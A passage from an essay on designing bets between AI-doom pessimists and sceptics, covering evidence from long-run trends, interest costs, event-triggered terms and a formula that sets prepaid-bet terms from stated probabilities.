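A long-run trend is better evidence than a short one, because random swings hid even a fairly steep trend in metal prices over ten years. But METR's series begins only in 2019, and no century-long record of AI data exists. Interest also makes long prepaid bets expensive. Over 25 years at 5 per cent, $100 grows to $339, so the pessimist would have to promise to repay more than that before the terms reflected any belief in doom.

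If pessimists won't name a date, the bet could start with an event instead. It might run for two years from the day an AI system first passes an agreed test, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares forecast. But the event may never happen, or the two sides may disagree about whether it has.

Both sides should also write down their probabilities before choosing the items and drop any item on which they nearly agree. This rule would have removed carbon dioxide from Ehrlich's 15 trends. Few items may remain, given how little the Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical groups changed each other's minds.

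The stated probabilities can then set the price of a prepaid bet, through the same formula turned around:

Y = X(1 + r)^T ÷ (1 − p)

A pessimist who receives $100 now and repays it after three years, at 5 per cent annual interest, should be willing to promise up to about $232 if they put the chance of doom at 50 per cent, and up to about $1,158 if they put it at 90 per cent. Terms like these would reveal much more than Yudkowsky's did. They would also give the loser a stronger reason not to pay, and a pessimist who sincerely expected doom and spent everything beforehand might not have $1,158 left.
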